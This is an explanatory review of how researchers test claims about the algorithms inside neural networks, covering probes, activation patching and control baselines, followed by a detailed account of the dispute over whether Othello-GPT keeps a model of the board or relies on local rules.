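# Disputes over the algorithms inside language models and what internal evidence settled

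## What a claim about a network's algorithm says and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of it. Its developers choose the network's layout and the text it trains on, but they do not write the steps it uses to get from a question to an answer. Training produces those steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the predictions improve, and it leaves no description of them. Researchers can therefore agree about everything a network outputs and still disagree about how it produces those outputs. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by examining the numbers inside the network.

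The disagreement is easiest to see without a neural network. Suppose two short programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One uses a loop that adds each number in turn, so for n = 4 its running total goes 1, 3, 6, 10. The other computes n(n+1)/2, so it multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20, then halves that to get 10. The answers match for every n, so it is impossible to tell from inputs and outputs alone which program is running. Only the intermediate values differ. On the way to 10, the loop holds a 6, while the formula program holds a 20. The programs also respond differently to tampering. Changing the loop's running total from 6 to 7 partway through makes it finish at 11, whereas the formula program has no running total to change.

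A claim about a neural network's algorithm is a claim that the network reaches its outputs through particular intermediate steps, not merely that its outputs are right. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an algorithm precisely as a graph, with nodes for the input, nodes for the output, and inner nodes that hold the intermediate values. A loop that adds numbers one at a time and a formula that gives the same sum directly differ only in their inner nodes. To claim that a network runs the loop is to claim that something inside it corresponds to the running totals, and that each total depends on the one before.

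### Inside a transformer

The networks in these disputes are mostly transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or single moves if the input is a game. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every later component reads from and adds to. The components are arranged in layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the stream after any layer equals the embedding plus everything the attention and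 MLP blocks have added so far, so a researcher can ask how much any one block contributed. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Anyone with the weights can record every activation and overwrite any of them, which is more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. This access does not by itself explain what the network does. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that one could in principle write out a whole model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining what it does in a given context.

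### What outputs can show

Outsiders can examine only the outputs of many commercial models. Millière and Buckner argue that outputs are insufficient evidence about mechanism, because a person and a model may pass the same test by quite different means. The two summing programs are a simple example of this problem.

A model's outputs can still be evidence against a claim about its algorithm. Cognitive psychologists have long inferred mental procedures from reaction times and patterns of error, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend the same approach for language models. They cite a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A procedure that kept a tally while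 going through the list should do about equally well on both. The errors are therefore good evidence against a plain tally, but they are consistent with many other procedures.

### What probes can show

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations. The network's weights don't change during this training. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while more elaborate probes add hidden layers.

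A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, not because the network has. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had a randomly chosen label. Nothing in English predicts a random label, so a probe can only memorise it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did almost equally well on the real labels, but the hidden-layer probe was much better at memorising random ones, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

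*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the random control task is unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solution is simply to memorise each word's label.

The other worry matters more for claims about algorithms, and no choice of probe removes it. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers i, j and k and outputs their sum. Its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit will recover i + j perfectly, but that partial sum doesn't affect the output because the network multiplies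 it by zero.

This happens in trained networks too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task because it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a matching network trained on ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on other text. On the full training data, starting the same type of network from random embeddings cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

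A probe can also find the wrong thing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for the truth of statements that did badly on negated statements, which suggests that they had picked up something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. The paper treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. Barez and colleagues are more cautious about low accuracy, because the probe may be too weak to read the information in the form the network stores it.

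### What interventions can show

An intervention changes activations during a run to test whether the output changes as an account predicts. The crudest kind is ablation, which switches a component off. Activation patching is more informative. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and overwrites one component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses to pick the answer.

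Patching can also test a specific algorithm. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, and the hypothesis that it first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, a researcher can run the network on 4, 5 and 6, copy the activations at that location, and insert them into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. A full test would repeat this for every pair of inputs. In the tiny network with the zero weight, the same swap on the i + j unit leaves the output at 6. A claim about the algorithm has to pass this intervention, so it fails for that network even though the probe succeeds.

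Interventions can also mislead. Ablating a component may change nothing because another part of the network compensates, so a null result does not prove that the component was idle. A patch may also produce the predicted output through a path that the network does not normally use. Even a dramatic effect can reveal little about the procedure behind it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in which researchers found an internal feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded across languages and reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it was unlikely to represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself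 as the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature influences the output but does not reveal the steps in between.

Results are also usually partial. A circuit is the set of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Ideally, it would be both necessary for the behaviour and sufficient to produce it, but according to Barez and colleagues, it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. A second mechanism could therefore be operating alongside the one that the researchers found.

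### Reading the weights, and control baselines

An intervention was unnecessary in the tiny adding network because the output weights (0, 1, 0) show which unit matters. Evidence from weights also holds for every input, not only for those that someone tried. But in a network with billions of weights, inspection alone explains very little, and researchers need hypotheses from probes or interventions to know where to look.

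Any of these methods can mislead without a control baseline, which is the same measurement made where the hypothesised algorithm cannot be present. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained version of BERT, another early language model. Although the model's weights were random, a simple probe on its activations could tell positive from negative film reviews to some extent. Random processing preserves much of the information in the input, and a probe can use it.

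Chance is often the wrong standard of comparison. If chance is 50% and a probe scores 80% on a trained network and 75% on an untrained copy, training accounts for five points, not thirty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes comparisons with partly trained networks and networks with a single block randomised, which help to show when in training and where in the network a result arises.

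### Levels of description

Some apparent disagreements come from describing the same system in different ways. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for any system that processes information: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what it is physically made of. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) compares a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina and a silicon chip. All three are alike in what they compute, although the retina is made of cells and the chip of circuits. The two summing programs compute the same thing by different procedures, and either could run on any computer.

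Accounts at different levels can be compatible. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a system of symbols and rules may correctly describe the problem people solve when they use language, even if the mechanism that solves it is closer to a neural network and only approximates the rules. But Marr denied that the levels are really independent, since the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware.

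### How a dispute can end

An experiment settles a dispute if the rival hypotheses predicted different results inside the network and one prediction failed. Each hypothesis must therefore make a specific prediction before the experiment, as the hypothesis about x + y does when it predicts 12.

A claim about a network's algorithm is underdetermined if the available evidence fits two or more incompatible accounts. More evidence may or may not resolve this, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can pass the same causal tests on one network.

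A dispute can also end when the rival claims turn out to be compatible or to differ over the meaning of a term. For example, a "world model" is an internal representation of the state of the process that generates the data, used to make predictions, but people disagree about how complete or tidy the representation has to be. Two researchers could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether to call the result a world model.

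Researchers have used these methods in three disputes. The first is whether Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, keeps a model of the board or relies on a collection of local rules. The second concerns networks that learn to add modulo a number, so that sums wrap around as hours do, and whether the procedures researchers call the "clock" and the "pizza" are two algorithms or one. The third is whether in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its stored weights, is gradient descent. Gradient descent reduces an error step by step by moving parameters against the slope of the error.

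Engineers also use gradient descent to train these networks, which can cause confusion. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) distinguishes the algorithm that a trained network runs from the algorithm that trained it. The question is whether the trained network, with its weights fixed, carries out its own gradient descent in its activations as it processes the prompt.

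## The case that Othello-GPT keeps a model of the board

A network that predicts the next token very well may have learned only surface statistics, a long list of correlations between tokens that leaves out the process that produced them. It may instead have formed a world model that it uses to predict. Ordinary language is poorly suited to testing this, because nobody can write down the full state of the world that a text describes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) therefore used the board game Othello, where the state of the world is the position on the board. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, this study and its first follow-up are perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form world models.

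### The flipping rule

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Suppose the rows are A to H from the top and the columns are 1 to 8. The first two moves of a game might go like this:

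| | C5 | C6 | D4 | D5 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | black | white | white | black |
| Black plays C5 | black | empty | black | black | white | black |
| White plays C6 | black | white | black | white | white | black |

Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against the black one on E5, so D5 turns black. White can now legally play C6, because D5 lies on the diagonal between C6 and the white disc on E4. That move turns D5 white again. The written record of these moves is just "C5, C6", which leaves out D5, although D5 changed colour twice and C6 was legal only because of the first change.

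### Legal moves without memorised games

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position. It has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves. They gave it no board or rules, and nothing in the input indicated that C5 is next to C6.

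The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time on games outside the training set, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A second network, trained on a much smaller collection of championship games, made illegal top predictions 5.17% of the time.

The 0.01% figure makes the model look slightly better than it is because it counts only the highest-scoring prediction. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but grew with the number of moves, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

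Li and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised its training games. Black has four possible opening moves, and they trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with one of them, C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, including in games that began with C5, which it could not have memorised because none were in its training data.

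However, this result doesn't show that the network represents a board. A shortcut that predicts legal moves from a few recent moves nearby would also work in games with a new opening. Some of the test positions were also not new, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The experiment rules out a lookup table of games, but many other procedures could still explain the result, so Li and colleagues examined the network's activations.

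### Reading the board from the activations

The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error that each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
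| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe, which had one hidden layer, recovered almost the whole board from the network trained on synthetic games. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time at most layers of the untrained network, so the probe's extra power does not explain this result. Training must have changed the activations in a way that makes the board much easier to recover.

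The network's activations might encode the board itself, or they might encode simpler features from which the probe computes the board. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation is inherently nonlinear. The first claim has held up better than the second.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its internal model of the board to choose moves. They changed one square in that model and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

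1. Run the network on an unfinished game, and use the probe to read the board from the activations at the latest move. Choose a square to change, for example E6 from white to black.
2. Measure the probe's error relative to the altered board. Adjust the activations in small steps that reduce this error, until the probe reports a black disc on E6. In symbols, each step replaces the activations x with x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the error and α is the step size. The weights of the probe and the network stay fixed.
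3. Feed the altered activations into the next layer, then repeat the adjustment on that layer's output. Continue to the last layer.
4. Compare the network's top predictions with the moves that are legal on the altered board. Count each illegal move that it includes and each legal move that it misses as an error.

The repetition in step 3 matters because the activations at earlier moves still carry information about the real board. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the sixth layer restored its original colour. The change lasted when they repeated the edit at later layers. The starting layer also mattered, because the earliest layers don't yet represent the board reliably and an edit that begins in the last layers leaves too little computation to update the predictions.

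Across 1,000 test cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered boards. On another 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The second result is harder for a sceptic to explain, because those boards could not have appeared in training, yet the network still predicted the moves that the rules allow.

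Li and colleagues also used these edits to find which squares mattered for a particular move, changing one square at a time and recording how far the move's probability fell. In the synthetic network, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal, namely an opponent's disc in between and the player's own disc at the far end. If a move trapped discs along two lines, breaking one line did not remove the prediction, which is correct because the other line still made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also mattered, as one might expect of a network trained on games between players who were trying to win.

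### How the choice of labels produced a "nonlinear" board

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the interventions were strong evidence but was suspicious of the nonlinear probe. He expected transformers to store features as directions in their activations, because they consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily pick out a direction. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes two possible explanations. The network might store the board in a nonlinear form, or it might store simpler features linearly, with the probe computing the board from them. By Nanda's account, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted the second, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, expected the first.

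The clue was a neuron in Othello-GPT that responded on odd-numbered moves when one square was white and the next square on the diagonal was black. On even-numbered moves it responded to the opposite colours. Black usually moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so the neuron can be described more simply as responding when the first disc belongs to the opponent and the second to the player whose turn it is. The network predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so "mine" and "yours" are more convenient categories for it than "black" and "white".

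A little algebra shows why a linear probe failed on the original labels. Let v be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when v and t are equal. A linear probe would need weights a, b and c such that av + bt + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding them gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding them gives c < 0, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can combine v and t to get the colour, and Nanda suggests that the nonlinear probe had learned to do this.

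The original error rates fit this explanation. About 47% of squares were occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half the discs, or about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes on the synthetic network were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the new labels systematically on the same trained network. With black, white and empty as the labels, their best linear probe was 75.0% accurate and their best nonlinear probe 98.7%. With mine, yours and empty, a linear probe reached 90.9% after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh. Simply choosing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%. (Their linear probe on an untrained network reached only 37%, far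 below the 73% or so that Li and colleagues had found, so the 61.8% is a safer baseline.)

Relabelling also made the interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer, in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction, instead of searching for suitable activations by gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 with the older method and 2.72 with no intervention. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 and 2.73.

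The first study's measurements still hold, and a linear probe cannot read black and white from Othello-GPT. But the researchers had chosen those categories themselves, and they were wrong to infer that the network's own representation was nonlinear. Wattenberg helped write the paper that confirmed Olah's prediction.

Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which quantity one looks for. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical neuron, in a network that computes gravity, whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents distance squared, which appears in Newton's law, linearly.

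The case for "mine" and "yours" rests on attention patterns as well as a better probe score. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own 8-layer network and found that nearly every head in its third and fourth layers fitted one of these two patterns. These heads gather information the network needs to represent the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

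### How the network builds the board

The network's method for telling empty squares from occupied ones is the easiest part of its board model to explain. A square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the list of moves, and occupied from then on. Nanda and colleagues used the weights to calculate what the first layer's attention heads write into the residual stream when a move appears. This vector pointed roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 is exactly opposite). Their probe told empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention block and 98.9% immediately after it.

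Colours are harder, because any move can flip discs several squares away. Othello-GPT cannot update the board after each move for a whole game, as a programmer probably would, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has 8 layers. Even so, Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "flipped", meaning that the latest move turned over the disc on a given square. Their probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, rose from about 75 in the first layer to 97 in the sixth. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's predictions moved towards those for a board where the disc had not turned over. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a weaker effect than editing the colours directly. They regard this as a hint about how the network computes the board, and they do not have the complete procedure.

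Linear probes treat the board representation as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found some structure in this representation in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each state, then combines them. It was still 99% accurate, with little more than half as many parameters.

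The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belonged to neighbouring squares. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. As a control, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial encodings of the same boards, with a random vector for each combination of square and state. There, the distances explained 24% of the variation, so the probe and patterns in the game account for some of the apparent geometry, but less than half.

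They could also edit several squares at once with almost no errors. This slightly overstates how well the edits work, because they tried many edit strengths for each test case. They don't claim that Othello-GPT itself represents squares and states separately.

### Boards that a network holds but does not use

Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT to find out how large a network has to be to represent the board. Even a network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes on one-layer networks recovered the board about as well as probes on the first layer of the 8-layer network, which were 90.8% accurate.

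But when the researchers replaced the board encoded in a one-layer network's activations with a different one, its predictions did not change accordingly, although those of a network with four layers and one head did. The board can be decoded from the one-layer network's activations, but it does not drive the predictions. The network converts its activations into logits after its only layer, so it has no later layer in which to work out which moves the board allows.

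In the 8-layer network, the probes were most accurate in the last few layers, at 99.5%, but edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the network finishes building its model of the board by the middle layers and uses it there. They suspect that it relies more on surface statistics late in the game.

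Nanda and colleagues found something similar by a different method. From about move 30 onwards, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board, so the network can't be deriving its moves from a finished board in those cases. Yet changing the network's internal board after move 30 still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention. They hypothesize that the network contains several mechanisms and that the board is only one of them.

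### Whether the board counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the researchers behind this work, later defined the term "world model" in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They require a simple function, such as a linear probe, that maps a network's activations to a simplified state of the world, and they add three conditions to exclude trivial cases.

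The world model must be learned, meaning that an equally simple function could not extract it from the input. The colours of the discs meet this requirement, since they depend on the moves in a complicated way and probes on untrained networks recover them poorly. Information about which squares are occupied does not, because a weighted sum of the input tokens reveals it.

It must also be emergent, meaning here that it cannot be read directly from the output. Othello-GPT's output is a set of scores for next moves, and a list of legal moves does not determine the colours of many discs. Finally, it must be causal, so that changing it changes the output in the way the model of the world predicts. The interventions are the evidence for this and the strongest part of the case.

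By this definition Othello-GPT has a world model, and Beckmann and Queloz likewise treat it as a compelling example of a network that tracks a changing external state. Millière and Buckner are more cautious. They call the Othello studies tentative evidence that transformers can acquire world models "at least in toy domains", and question how far the result extends to models of ordinary language, where representing the world would be much more demanding.

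This deliberately modest definition requires the network to represent the current state, but not to simulate what would happen after a move. It also allows the world model to explain only part of the network's behaviour. The 2025 paper accepts that Othello-GPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its board model, and critics have based their case on those heuristics and on tests of whether the board model is coherent.

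## The case that Othello-GPT relies on local rules or a partial model

An ordinary Othello program needs only one flipping rule, which works in every direction and anywhere on the board. Critics of the world-model account mostly accept that researchers can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but they doubt that the network has such a general rule. Some think it works out the board using many special cases. Others think its model of the board is incomplete or inconsistent in ways that the original probes and interventions could not reveal.

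### A rule for one line of the board

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traced one of these special cases to a single neuron in the second layer. In words, its rule is that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as the opponent's. The four squares form a line from the edge of the board to the centre. D4 is one of the four squares that hold a disc from the start, so the rule works without checking that it is occupied.

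Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black. The move traps the two white discs and turns them black, so B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the player who just moved, and the rule gives the right answer. But suppose B4, C4, D4 and E4 are all white, F4 is empty, and A4 is legal only because it traps a disc along the top edge. Black traps nothing in column 4, so the discs there stay white, but the rule still marks B4, C4 and D4 as black because it depends only on whether the squares are occupied, not on who occupies them.

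Lin and colleagues found that later layers correct such mistakes, although the network then takes longer to reach the right colours. They also found that attention heads in the first layer bring in information about whether B4 had already been played. If it had not, a first-layer neuron activates and suppresses the second-layer neuron.

The rule does not carry over to equivalent lines elsewhere on the board, so the network must handle those lines differently. Lin and colleagues suspect that it has many similar rules, each roughly right, whose contributions add up or cancel out. When they probed every layer, the encoded state of a square often changed back and forth over the first five layers, as one would expect from such a process. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, regardless of which moves they were. This shortcut is useful because nobody can legally play in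 a corner in the first few moves.

One traced rule and some suggestive patterns are limited evidence about a whole network. Lin and colleagues call the bag of heuristics their "best guess" and say they cannot rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside it.

### From the board to the legal moves

The evidence for local rules is more extensive in the later layers, where the network selects legal moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal and found 610 neurons that each detected a particular group of these patterns almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.99. In the fifth to seventh layers, three quarters of the patterns had such a neuron tied to a single move.

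In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions such as "Does D5 hold an opponent's disc?" Each prediction of a neuron's activity used the answers to at most four questions, which could concern the state of any square, the latest move, or the discs that move had flipped.

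In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. The other neurons may still follow rules that the trees could not capture. A neuron that depends on five conditions at once is too complicated for a tree of this depth, and some rules may be spread over several neurons.

To test whether the rules matter, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, either of which would make a move there legal (for example, a diagonal line and a row). They switched off the neurons that the trees linked to the first pattern, then compared positions that contained only the first pattern with positions that contained only the second. The table shows how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value.

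| Squares tested | Positions with the first pattern | Positions with the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| The 48 outside the central 4×4 area | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons affect the moves that their rules describe. The paper's abstract reports an effect 5 to 10 times as strong as in the control positions, but this holds only for the 48 outer squares and the stricter measures. Across all 60 squares, the average fall in probability was less than twice that in the control positions (0.057 compared with 0.031). The model also still predicted most moves without their neurons, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis is missing other mechanisms.

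These results are consistent with the network representing the board. The decision trees mostly test the colours of discs, which the network has to work out from the list of moves. A neuron that detects a trapped diagonal therefore needs something like a representation of the board as its input.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the network holds a second copy of the board. Their linear probe was 99.4% accurate after the sixth layer. When they erased the directions it used and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, the rate for random guessing among three states. This rules out a second copy that a linear probe could read at that layer, but not one in a more complicated form.

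### Whether many rules can amount to an algorithm

Several replies to the post by Lin and colleagues questioned the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. One commenter compared the network to an ordinary program that checks whether moves are legal. The source code may be a few short loops, but a processor running it performs a long series of local checks. If a machine performed all the checks at once, an observer could easily mistake them for unrelated rules.

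The commenter borrowed a criterion from circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple logical operations can compute. Under this criterion, a collection of local checks counts as an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them. The 1,036 patterns meet it, because listing every combination of a square, a direction and a number of discs to trap that fits on the board produces exactly those patterns.

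But that is a fact about Othello, and the network's own rules may be less orderly. The A4 rule ignores colours, so it is not a correct instance of the flipping rule, and the same neuron has no equivalent rule for other lines. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes a more systematic set of flipping rules, each of which specifies a direction, the number of discs to flip and the square where the line ends. If the network's neurons follow this template closely, there is much less difference between a bag of rules and an algorithm.

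Another commenter pointed out that a transformer's design may leave few alternatives to local rules. Suppose one component works out which discs each move flips. At move 20, it needs the colours after move 19. If the network finishes computing those colours in its sixth layer, only components in the seventh layer or later can use them at move 20. The network therefore has to work from partial information about earlier boards, and rules that are usually right are one way to do this. One of the post's authors agreed that Othello-GPT might be close to the best solution its design allows.

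So the network may compute the board using local rules, which would conflict with the world-model account only if a world model requires a compact procedure.

### Whether different routes to a board lead to the same predictions

The second objection concerns whether the network keeps track of the board, regardless of how it computes it. If it does, it should allow the same continuations from a given position whatever order of moves led there.

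Checking single predictions is a poor test of whether a model tracks the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that gives every column the same probability on every turn keeps no record of the game. Yet in a grid 1,000 rows high, its prediction is legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are almost never full.

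Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations. They counted a move as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%.

1. The compression test uses two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the network allows after the first sequence and check that it also allows them after the second. A single mismatch gives a score of zero for that pair.
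2. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different boards. Some continuations are legal on the first board but not on the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that appear in its predictions.

They applied both tests to the two networks from the original Othello study.

| Network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
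|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In a second experiment, which gave a similar result, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's move with a different legal one while it generated a game. With no replacements, both networks produced entirely legal games. When the researchers replaced a random 10% of moves, the championship network completed 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic network.

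The network in which researchers had found an almost complete representation of the board did better in this study's Othello tests, although people often cite the study as evidence against world models. The championship network was the one that failed. It had already done worse than the other network on illegal moves and board probes, but the gap was much smaller there.

Part of the championship network's low score may also come from what it learned to predict. Good players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, and Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, note that a network trained on such games has no way to tell the two apart. They also criticise the probability threshold as arbitrary. A legal but terrible move might get a probability of 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after another, and the compression test would count this as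 a failure. The illegal moves after replacements are harder to explain this way. But the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, so the comparison does not show whether the choice of games or their number was responsible.

### What carries over to a new task

A network could pass both tests and still represent the board in a form useful only for predicting moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving networks a little extra training on new tasks. In each of 100 tasks, every Othello board had a random label of 0 or 1, and the network saw 100 examples. The researchers then checked how it labelled other sequences of moves. A network that processes its input as a board should give the same label to any two sequences that reach the same board, and should treat different boards as separate cases.

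The transformer in this study was larger than Othello-GPT, with 12 layers, and its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is uninformative.

| Transformer | Same label for the same board | Different boards kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| No Othello training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning Othello did not make the transformer treat identical boards more consistently, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when they had the same legal moves, compared with 0.625 when their legal moves differed. Four other types of network also scored lower on boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks generalise based on which moves are legal rather than on the full board.

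They found a similar pattern when they trained networks to output the board directly. Mamba, a type of network, often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one, so it had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

The same paper also contains contrary evidence. In three further tasks, the networks had to learn a property of the whole board, such as which colour had more discs. Earlier Othello training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at identifying the majority colour, from 85.5% to 96.5% at comparing the top and bottom halves of the board, and from 96.7% to 99.6% at counting discs along the edges. Gains of this size are hard to explain if the network had kept only a list of legal moves, because the majority colour depends on every disc.

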